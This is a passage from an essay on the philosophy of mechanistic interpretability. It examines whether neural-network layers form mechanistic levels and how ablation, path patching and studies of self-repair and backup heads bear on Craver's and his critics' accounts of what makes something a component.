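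In transformers the objection can take a subtler form. The residual stream vector after layer 20 is a running total, and one of its terms is m(3), which the MLP in layer 3 added. In his broad sense of levels, Craver counts the parts of an aggregate as being at a lower level than the aggregate, as ions are at a lower level than the current they make up. So m(3) is at a lower level than the total after layer 20. But "layer 20" can mean either that total or only what layer 20 itself adds, a(20) + m(20), which doesn't include m(3). The ambiguity is easy to miss because researchers who study "layer 20's activations" are often studying the total, which includes contributions from every layer up to that point.

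### Wheels and cars

Image classifiers provide a more plausible reason to treat layers as levels. Olah and colleagues describe a car-detecting neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. It takes input from neurons in earlier layers that detect windows and wheels, and it responds to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. They write that one can observe "how a car is composed from wheels and windows". Because a wheel is part of a car, the wheel detector may seem to be part of the car detector, one level down.

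This confuses the detectors with what they detect. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A wheel is part of a car, but this is a relation between contents. The vehicles are neurons in different layers, and the wheel neuron's activation is a cause of the car neuron's. The wheel neuron finishes computing its activation before the car neuron begins, just as h1 finishes before the output unit begins.

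In other InceptionV1 circuits, earlier neurons feed later ones without detecting parts of what the later ones detect. The dog-recognition system has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A left-facing head is a kind of dog head, not a part of one. The curve detectors are excited by earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and inhibited by earlier detectors of curves facing the opposite way, and an opposite curve is neither a part nor a kind of the curve in question. The car neuron feeds a layer with no dedicated car neuron, because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The content is still a car, although it is now one layer later. In each case an earlier neuron influences a later one through a weight. If such a connection counted as a difference of level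 whenever the contents were part and whole, a neuron's level would depend on how the objects detected, such as cars, are put together.

"Car detector" can also mean the whole circuit that recognises cars, rather than the one neuron. The wheel neurons and the car neuron are all components of that circuit, so they are all at a lower level than its activity.

### "Levels of abstraction"

People were calling layers levels before the research on circuits began. In their *Nature* review *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that deep networks learn "representations of data with multiple levels of abstraction". Each module in the stack turns the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one at a higher level. For images, they say, the first layer typically detects edges, and the second detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third may combine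 motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts.

They use "abstraction" to mean, roughly, keeping the differences that matter for a task and ignoring the others. Their example is the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may have very similar ones. A classifier has to give both Samoyeds the same label and the wolf a different one.

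Their account of images contains an order of processing, an increase in abstraction and a part-whole relation among the things in the picture. All three run in the same direction here, so a single word could cover them without confusion. "Composing", their word for how a network puts simple modules together, has a similar double meaning. Composing two functions in mathematics means applying one to the result of the other, which puts them in a sequence, while composing a car out of wheels and windows makes them parts of something larger. The phrase "levels of processing" has also had more than one meaning. The psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart, who made it famous in 1972, defined the levels by depth of semantic or cognitive processing, as Craver notes.

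Rabiza writes that the mechanisms of convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them, form "multilevel hierarchies" in which lower-level activities are components that enable higher-level phenomena. In his example, convolution (the sliding of the filters) is crucial for mapping features, and repeated feature mapping becomes part of the mechanism of classification "in fully connected layers", which are the last layers of the network. Taken literally, the example puts convolution at a lower level than something that happens only after it. He also describes how "each network level" makes the input more abstract, where "level" seems to mean "layer".

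Rabiza's chapter can be read more charitably, with classification by the whole network as the phenomenon at the top. Applying a filter at one position is then a component in producing a feature map, and producing feature maps is a component in classifying the image. Those are mechanistic levels in Craver's sense, and the fully connected layers contribute to classification alongside the convolutional ones. Much of the chapter supports this reading. Rabiza introduces hierarchies of mechanisms with Craver's diagram, and in his account of the curve circuit, the whole is the circuit and the parts are families of neurons within it. When he lists layers among a network's components, he is right that a layer can be at a lower level than something the whole network does. Researchers have to test whether a given layer is a component in that activity, since some networks perform almost as well with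 a layer deleted.

### Does abstraction rise with depth?

The story about edges and objects is also an empirical claim, and researchers have tested versions of it, usually with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations at one layer. If it succeeds, the property is easy to read off from that layer, although the network may not use it.

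*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported the best-known early result for language. It studied BERT, an influential transformer that turned sentences into vectors for use in other tasks. Probes located the steps of traditional language software in different regions of BERT, in the expected order: parts of speech, grammatical structure, the names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

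Newer work supports parts of this picture. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) examines the geometry of activations in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama without training probes. In the early layers, a geometric property of a token has a correlation of up to 0.8 with whether the token is a grammatical word, such as "the", or one with more meaning of its own. The evidence that meaning emerges late is weaker, and the paper describes it as hints. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also uses geometry and reports that its results partly confirm the order from syntax to semantics.

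*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of the field, casts some doubt on the idea that syntax is located in the early layers. It collected 56 studies that had used probes to locate syntactic information, and the probes most often did best in the middle layers. It describes a gradual and overlapping change across depth instead of a strict pipeline. The count is only rough, because studies disagree about where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

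Image models come closer to a steady rise in abstraction. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) extracts features from six of the 24 layers in a large version of the image-and-text model CLIP. The early layers have features for colours and simple textures, the middle ones for objects, and the late ones for whole scenes. The evidence is largely example images that activate each feature, so sorting the features depends a good deal on human judgement. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) measures how well probes can recover spatial information from each layer of a 12-layer image classifier. Probes for the boundaries of objects did best at layer 5, and probes for how far away things are did best at layer 8, perhaps because judging distance requires clues from the whole picture. Both did worse by layer 12, with precision on boundaries falling from 0.833 to 0.617. This drop is consistent with a steady rise in abstraction,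 because a network that has to name the object in a picture can discard the exact position of its edges.

In language models, abstraction more often seems to peak in the middle. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested the layers of three models on a standard collection of text tasks, and on nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, compare models with recordings of people's brains as they process language. The middle layers best predict the recordings, and their activations also vary along the largest number of independent directions. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is building complex features of meaning there. In *Unveiling the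 Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies Alibaba's Qwen3, the middle layers show the strongest signs of turning particular words into general rules, while the outer layers mostly preserve information about the input and move it around. This paper has the advantage of intervening on layers and attention heads as well as reading from them.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looks for signs of whether a model's answer is correct. In five models, these signs were clearest between 56 and 70 percent of the way through the network, for example at layer 21 of 32 in one version of Llama. The proposed explanation is that the late layers compress what the model has computed into a prediction of the next token. The study only tested layers past the halfway point, so it is evidence that the signs weaken towards the end, but not that they strengthen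 before then.

The difference between image classifiers and language models may come from what they have to produce. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that in deep linear networks, an idealisation in which the layers only multiply and add, the final layer becomes more abstract as the network gets deeper if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. A label such as "Samoyed" is more abstract than a photograph. It is less obvious that the next token is more abstract than the text before it, because a language model that has represented the general point of a sentence must still produce a particular word. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since real networks are not linear.

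*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) is the most direct test of a steady rise in abstraction. Bogdan gave two Llama models short texts about one, two or four objects. Probes had to predict properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, and whether pairs such as "church" and "organ" are related. For four objects, they had to distinguish valid analogies, such as "seed is to tree as egg is to chicken", from scrambled ones. In the smaller model, which has 28 layers, the properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This is close to what we would expect from a hierarchy of abstraction, although the last two ranges overlap.

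The larger model, with 80 layers, did not follow the pattern. Relations and analogies were clearest around layers 12 to 16, became much harder to read after that, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. None of the corresponding experiments on the small model produced two peaks. Bogdan suggests that abstraction may rise, fall and rise again, or that large models may have several hierarchies running in parallel.

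He also added about a hundred words of filler after the short texts and used probes to try to recover the texts' content from the final word. The best layers for this were deeper than before, but the probes recovered the same narrow fact, such as one about a church and an organ. A deep layer may therefore carry information from far back in a text without making it more abstract. Both models belong to the Llama family, and probes can detect only what is easy to read, so the double peak may not be a general feature of large models, but it does show that a steady rise can't be assumed.

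### Why a steady rise would not help

In the exclusive-or network, abstraction rises with each layer, as in the story about Samoyeds and wolves, if we measure abstraction by how many differences between inputs a layer ignores. There are four possible pairs of input values. The hidden layer distinguishes only three cases, because when exactly one input is 1, h1 and h2 have the same values whichever input it is. The output distinguishes two. Yet the output unit is not at a higher level than h1 or h2, because all three are components in the same computation and the activities of h1 and h2 are not parts of the output unit's activity.

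This crude kind of abstraction can never decrease from one layer to the next in a network whose layers take in only the previous layer's output. If two inputs produce exactly the same activations throughout one layer, they also produce the same activations in every later layer. This follows from the order of processing alone, regardless of which components are parts of others. Probes make a finer measurement of how easily one can read off a property that the activations still contain, and this ease can increase or decrease from layer to layer.

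If Bogdan's first suggestion about the large Llama is correct, the layers between its two peaks are more abstract than the later layers at the second peak. Someone who used "higher level" to mean both "more abstract" and "later" would then have to say that layer 20 is both higher and lower than layer 30. In Craver's sense, neither layer is at a higher level than the other, and both are at a lower level than any capacity of the model to which they contribute.

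## How can an experiment show that something is a component?

A layer is at a lower level than one of a model's capacities only if it contributes to that capacity, and a diagram of the network can't show whether it does. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since many of the cells in an animal navigating a maze don't contribute to the navigation. In his 2007 book, Craver tried to set out what an experiment on a brain has to show before we can call something a component. His answer and the dispute that followed apply fairly directly to neural networks.

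### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver called his test mutual manipulability. As Craver and colleagues restate it, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing, meaning that it belongs to the mechanism responsible for S's ψ-ing, if three conditions hold:

- X is a part of S.
- Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Bottom-up experiments disable or stimulate a part and record what the whole system does, while top-down experiments activate the whole system and record what the part does. Researchers use both kinds on neural networks. Ablation and patching are bottom-up, and recording activations while varying the prompt is top-down.

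The exclusive-or network illustrates both directions of the test. Its output is y = h1 − 2·h2, and h2 is active only when both inputs are 1. On the input (1,1), forcing h2 from 1 to 0 changes y from 0 to 2. In the other direction, changing the input from (1,0) to (1,1) raises h2 from 0 to 1. So h2 seems to pass the test for being a component.

Showing that a part responds to the input isn't enough to establish that it is a component, and neither is showing that disabling it changes the output. Suppose a programmer adds a unit that copies x1 but has an outgoing weight of zero. The unit responds to the input, yet disabling it doesn't change the output. Probes can't show whether a part affects the output, because they only read activations. Craver counted failing both tests as evidence that a part is irrelevant, and left mixed cases undecided.

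### Why nobody can intervene on a whole

The problem is what counts as a "change". Craver took his notion of an experimental change from the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's account, an ideal intervention on A with respect to B must change A and may affect B only through A. For example, a doctor testing whether lowering blood pressure prevents headaches should not use a drug that also relieves pain.

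*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that no top-down experiment can meet this standard. A whole can't behave differently unless at least one of its parts does, so any intervention that changes the whole also changes a part. If the intervention changed one by changing the other, the part and the whole would be cause and effect, which Craver rules out. It must therefore change both by separate routes, as the drug does with blood pressure and pain, and so it is not ideal.

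Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists partly of certain cells releasing potassium ions. A touch causes both the release and the folding, and nobody can intervene on the folding alone to see whether the ions respond. It follows that nothing ever meets the condition of mutual manipulability. If that condition defines what a component is, then nothing is ever a component, though Craver maintains that it is only a sufficient condition. The argument doesn't apply to bottom-up experiments, since parts can change without any change in what the whole does.

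The same goes for exclusive-or. Moving the input from (1,0) to (1,1) changed x2, which changed h1 and h2, which changed y. Every step ran from earlier to later, even though the move looked like a change to the whole computation that reached h2 from above. Krickel builds a solution on this kind of observation in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018). In her view, the experiments show causal relations between a part and particular stages of the phenomenon, and constitution itself remains non-causal.

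### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues took a similar route in 2021. An experimenter can't tap a worm's backing away, but can tap its head, which provides the input, and record from a sensory neuron while the worm backs away. Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, therefore mentions only inputs, parts and outputs. Four results are jointly sufficient to show that X's φ-ing is a component:

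- When an experimenter provides the input but inhibits X's φ-ing, the output changes or fails to appear.
- When an experimenter stimulates X's φ-ing, the output appears.
- When an experimenter provides the input and the output appears, X's φ-ing occurs too.
- The φ-ing in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the φ-ing in the top-down one, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

Without the matching condition, two unrelated effects could pass for one mechanism. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes a touch neuron fire faster, and making the neuron fire fast enough kills it, but brushing the worm can't kill the neuron. In the exclusive-or network, setting h2 to 50 on the input (1,1) gives an output of −98. We would learn little from this about how the network computes exclusive-or, because h2 is always 0 or 1 when nobody intervenes.

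h1 does well by these standards. On the input (0,0), forcing h1 to 1 gives an output of 1, the same as when one input is on. But on the input (1,0), forcing h2 to 1 gives −1, whereas the output is normally 0 when h2 is active. To get 0, the experimenter would also have to raise h1 to 2. So stimulating h2 changes the output without producing the right one, and h2 passes only if we read the condition loosely, as requiring that one can control the output through the part.

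The matching condition doesn't catch this problem because 1 is a normal value for both h1 and h2, even though no input sets both to 1 at once. The same problem can arise in larger networks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and that the model may behave erratically in those states. Patching in an activation from another text is usually safer than patching in zeros, but it only keeps each part realistic on its own, so the combination may still be one that no input would produce.

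Craver and colleagues treat all these experiments as evidence. They think causal betweenness makes the claim that X is a component true: the input contributes to producing X's activity, and X's activity contributes to producing the output. They call this "a kind of causal mediation". A part can therefore be a component even if the experiments don't detect it. People have two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of blood plasma, so removing one may make no difference. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, is a different case. The bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't change it, so no top-down experiment will pick it out.

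Every trained network has many parts that affect its output but that its inputs don't change. For example, the calculation of h2 subtracts a constant 1 from the sum of the inputs. Without that constant, the network would output −1 for (1,0), but no input alters it. Inputs also don't alter any of the weights in a language model during a forward pass.

### What does "between" mean?

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the new criterion can't separate components from everything else, as Craver wanted the old one to do. For example, brain scans show blood flow rising during mental tasks, and Craver excluded this rise from the mechanism because preventing it doesn't stop people from performing the task. The new criterion is only a sufficient condition, so it can't exclude anything. A part that fails one of the four tests may still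 be a component that the tests miss.

They also complain that constitution has become a kind of causation. Tapping the worm changes the input, and the worm's backing away changes the output, but neither changes the relation between input and output, which is now the phenomenon. Changing that relation would require rewiring the worm. The equivalent for a language model would be retraining it, whereas a new prompt only supplies a new input.

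Their most useful objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that some causal path leads from the input through the part to the output. The criterion would then require more evidence than necessary, because a top-down experiment and either one of the bottom-up experiments would establish the path without any matching. Or it might mean that an influence can travel the whole path in a single run, and the criterion would then require too little evidence. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case with a background condition that has three settings. The input affects the part only under one setting, and the part affects the output only under the other two. Each experiment can succeed under a suitable setting, although the input never affects the output through the part. For example, a language model might contain a head that responds to the subject of a question only in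 French texts and influences the answer only in English ones.

The bottom bracket is not a component on either reading, because pedalling has no effect on it. If we widen "between" to cover anything that has to be in place, gravity becomes a component of cycling. We could limit the candidates to parts of the bicycle, but under the 2021 account a mechanism no longer has to belong to a well-bounded object. For networks, a fairly simple solution is to count the fixed weights as part of how the components are organised. We can then require a component to respond to the input, and use the stronger reading.

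Kistler raises a different worry, that betweenness does away with levels. If a mechanism is a chain of activities, and each of those is itself a chain, we can keep substituting until a single chain of elementary steps remains. In the exclusive-or network, we would replace h1 with an addition and a threshold, and "h1" would be a label someone had chosen for the two together. He concludes that levels would then reflect convenience rather than anything we discover by experiment.

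This seems too strong, since the longer activity contains the addition whether or not anyone names it. But he is right that a path from input to output doesn't show where one component ends and the next begins. He suggests that experimenters use techniques suited to each level, such as an electrode for a neuron and a touch on the head for a worm. They would build a separate causal model for each candidate, then combine the models by checking which candidates lie inside which others in space and time.

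### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they first proposed in 2017, No De-Coupling, which makes the old problem into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, perhaps the components just are the parts that one can't avoid changing. Something is a component if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: the activities in the set are parts, in space and time, of the phenomenon.
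- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon, among the variables under study, is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- Minimality: removing any member would break the coupling.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives whatever further variables researchers add to the study.

Suppose someone proposes that h1 is the only component involved in computing exclusive-or. Every change of input that alters y also alters h1, so the coupling appears to hold. Then someone adds a new variable, an intervention that forces h2 to 0. On the input (1,1), this changes y from 0 to 2 but leaves h1 at 2. The coupling no longer holds, which shows that the proposed set of components was incomplete.

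Under this theory, both kidneys are components, though perhaps as members of different sets, and the bottom bracket is not. However, no finite series of experiments can establish the last condition, so a researcher can only keep trying to break the coupling and grow more confident with each failure. Anyone who has proposed a circuit can still usefully try this by looking for an intervention that changes the model's behaviour while leaving everything in the circuit as it was.

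Baumgartner and Casini later developed a related theory with Krickel. It relies on interventions that directly affect at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler argues that these interventions could identify only the first activity in a sequence, which would be a serious limitation in a network with dozens of layers.

### When nearly everything is in between

Finding a causal path from input to output in a brain takes years of work, but all such paths can be read from a neural network's design. In a transformer, the residual stream puts nearly every unit on a path from input to output. On the weaker reading of "between", a unit only has to be on such a path, so nearly every unit would count as a component in everything the model does.

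Researchers avoid this partly by choosing a narrower phenomenon. They patch activations between two prompts that differ only in the respect they are studying. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. The contrasting prompts have a start year ending in 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a unit may favour end years after 32. Patching in its activation from the contrasting prompt makes it favour years after 01 instead, so the model makes more mistakes. A unit that only signals that a number should come next will have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect. That unit may still be essential for producing a number, which is a different phenomenon.

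Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything later in the network, so it can't tell us which route mattered. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used on a small version of GPT-2, confines the change to chosen connections. The task there was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one not yet mentioned twice. To test the connection from one head, the sender, to a later head, the receiver, the method goes through these steps:

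1. Record the activations of all the heads on the original prompt and on a contrasting one.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the contrasting prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and save what the receiver would take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved value, and measure the change in the output.

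Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, no influence can reach the receiver through them. The receiver can also be the end of the residual stream. The experiment then measures what the sender contributes to the prediction without going through any later head. This experiment is close to the test that Baumgartner and Casini recommend for the stronger reading of "between", which is to hold the alternative routes fixed and check whether the input still makes a difference.

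*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths. A researcher hypothesizes that a set of paths mediates between input and output over some range of prompts, removes the contribution of all the others, and measures how closely the result matches the original model. Unlike the 2021 criterion, this procedure tests a falsifiable hypothesis about the parts left out as well as the parts included.

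Few effects in a large model are exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count. ACDC, an automated search method, patches connections one at a time and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. According to *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster form of path patching, the circuits found by such methods can be noisy and may omit components that make the right answer less likely. Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effects from gradients. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but treats effects as linear, which they may not be.

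Craver's definition sets no threshold, so researchers choose their own, and their choice partly determines the size of the circuit they report. The choice matters less if a few components account for most of the effect, which Rushing and Nanda think is usual, but it matters a good deal for borderline cases.

### Backups

The kidneys have a counterpart in networks. Suppose we add a unit to the exclusive-or network, in a new layer after h1 and h2, and let the output unit read from all three:

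b = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·b

On all four inputs, b is 0 and the network works as before. If we force h2 to 0 on the input (1,1), b becomes 1 and y is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, which is still the correct answer. Someone who relied on ablation would conclude that h2 does nothing. But if we hold b at its usual value of 0 while disabling h2, y is 2 again, which shows that h2 does contribute.

Something like this happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete played. They disabled the attention in one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's addition to the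 residual stream contributes to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they disable the layer and let the later layers respond.

When McGrath and colleagues disabled a layer, the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The relation between a layer's direct effect and the later compensation was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 percent of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, the practice of randomly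 switching units off, so dropout can't have caused the compensation.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three heads in the small GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, and traced 39 percent of the resulting compensation to two later heads. These two heads normally counteract the copying, and they do so less when there is less copying.

Rushing and Nanda then disabled single heads on ordinary text instead of one special task. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the results over a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model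 families. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before making its prediction, a model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head's output tends to make the vector smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. The effect occurs even when the removed head is in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can take over.

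A later component can also compensate for a removed head without being a backup, if it normally subtracts part of what the head adds. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3x. Ablation gives the right answer here, because 0.3x is the head's net contribution after the neuron's response. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. In Chinchilla, nearly all the compensation at layer 23 came from MLPs that subtract in this way, so the 92 percent figure is not evidence of backups.

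True backups do exist in the name-copying task. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later "backup" heads the residual stream that the main copying heads normally read, the backup heads copied names too. They also do so in some ordinary text, with nothing disabled. McGrath and colleagues ask whether a network's output should be attributed to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after that layer is removed. The answer depends on the phenomenon being explained. The main heads are components both in an intact model's completion of one of these sentences and in its capacity to copy names across all sorts of text, while a backup that is idle during the completion is a component only in the broader capacity. Likewise, unit b is a component in the altered network's capacity to keep computing exclusive-or after damage to h2, but not in its computing exclusive-or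 when undamaged.

A researcher who suspects a backup can disable several heads together. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted text, does this by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. The researcher can instead hold the later parts at their normal values, as we did with b, and measure only the direct effect. But this method can also miss a component, because a part may affect the answer only through later parts. In Chinchilla, the early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but disabling them did a great deal of damage.

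## Do neurons, heads, circuits and models form one hierarchy?

In a transformer, neurons, heads, circuits and the whole model do not form one hierarchy in which each is a part of the next. The neurons are in the MLPs, so no neuron is part of an attention head. Ablation and patching can show which units contribute to a capacity, but not how those units fit together.

### Two trees

The parts named in a transformer's design form a tree with two kinds of branch:

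model → layer → attention sublayer → head

model → layer → MLP → neuron

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Layers contain heads and neurons, and this hierarchy stays the same whatever task the model performs. It doesn't include circuits, because nobody designs them, or the residual stream, because it runs through every layer and isn't part of any single one.

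A mechanistic tree starts from a phenomenon and includes only the activities that contribute to it. Because levels are local, two tasks may have quite different trees, even in the same model.

If a mechanistic tree only left out parts of the design, it would keep the design's shape, with the task at the top, the contributing layers below it, and the contributing heads and neurons below those. But training may also have joined parts that are separate in the design. We can check for this by looking at how groups of parts overlap. In a tree, any two groups either share no parts or one contains the other, so if two groups overlap and each has a part the other lacks, no single tree can contain both.

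### How GPT-2 finds a name

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper that used path patching on this task, traced how it does so. Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In effect, the model works out which name has occurred twice and copies the other one. The paper identified 26 heads that take part and sorted them into seven classes, numbering the layers from 0 to 11:

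| Class | Heads | Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", use that copied information to detect the repeat by another route |
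| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | At the last word, pick up the signal about the repeat and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | Copy the name when the main name movers are disabled |

When the researchers replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the usual gap between the two names' scores. They left the MLPs running, so the circuit they described contains no individual neurons.

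The task is at the top level of this mechanism. What each class does is one level down, and what each head does is a level below that. Inside a head, further operations determine where to attend and what to copy from there.

The classes differ in how much organisation they have. The three name movers each add to the score of "Mary", and their contributions largely sum, so the group is close to an aggregate. Detecting the repeated name is more of a mechanism, because an induction head can do its part only after a previous-token head has copied the information it needs. We could therefore add a level for detecting the repeat, between the whole task and the three classes involved. That branch would have one more level than the others, which Craver's definition allows. Backup heads that are idle during a run are components only in the model's broader capacity to copy names.

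The circuit has heads in all 12 layers except layer 1. Six of these heads, from three classes, are in layer 10. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9 and the other is in layer 10. The class of name movers and layer 10 therefore have one head in common, but each also has heads that the other lacks, so no single tree can contain both.

The class is more useful than the layer for explaining the task because its heads do the same job, whereas layer 10 has one name mover that raises a name's score and a negative name mover that lowers it. If the layer's total output still contributes to the task, the layer is also at a lower level than the task. Craver's definition allows a head to be at a lower level than both its layer and its class. The resulting ordering is a strict partial order but not a tree.

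### A part made of parts of two things

Crossing groups also occur in biological networks. Craver's synapse includes part of each of the two cells it joins, so it overlaps with both without containing either or being contained by either. The synapse and the cells can all contribute to learning a maze, so even Craver's favourite example doesn't form a strict tree.

The connection between an S-inhibition head and a name mover is also missing from the containment tree, since it is neither a head nor part of one. It consists of the weights through which the first head writes to the residual stream, the stream itself, and the weights the second head uses to compute where it attends. It steers the name mover away from "John". Researchers can still intervene on this connection with path patching and describe it as a single object using Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights.

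Connections between heads are only partly like synapses. A synapse has its own location and molecules, while all the connections between heads pass through the same residual stream. A head also uses one set of output weights for all its outgoing connections, so those connections overlap. But the comparison does explain why a list of heads is an incomplete account of a mechanism, because two circuits could contain the same heads and differ in which heads influence which others.

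### Testing heads or testing connections

Researchers call these connections edges, and they often claim that a circuit consists of particular edges but test only the heads and MLPs those edges connect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission matters. They gave models five random words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the sixth. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text and used a fifth, mixed condition as a control. They ran the automated search ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, extracting 75 circuits.

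At first the circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words. Two circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits shared 38.5 percent of their combined edges if they came from the same band and 36.6 percent if they came from different bands.

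But the extra edges were useful for every band. Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. In the largest model, this helped with the other conditions 97 percent as much as with that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit did about as well on another search's data as on its own.

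Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that the two rules relied on different units, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, but it doesn't rule out specialisation inside a head or MLP, which the method couldn't detect.

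The looser and more common test of a circuit keeps every outgoing edge of any head or MLP with at least one selected edge. The stricter test keeps only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues applied both to the edges shared by all five conditions. Accuracy was higher on the looser test than on the stricter one, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. The equivalent in a brain would be claiming that one synapse is enough for a task, then testing the claim with all the cell's other synapses still working.

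### Are there many mechanisms for one task?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from similar evidence in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of edges that were enough for the model to find the right name with every other edge set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and GPT-2 answered every test sentence correctly with either set alone. The sets shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across both.

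They then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 results, while 7,382, more than a fifth of the model's edges, appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism and that many different mechanisms operate in the model at once. They distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after damage.

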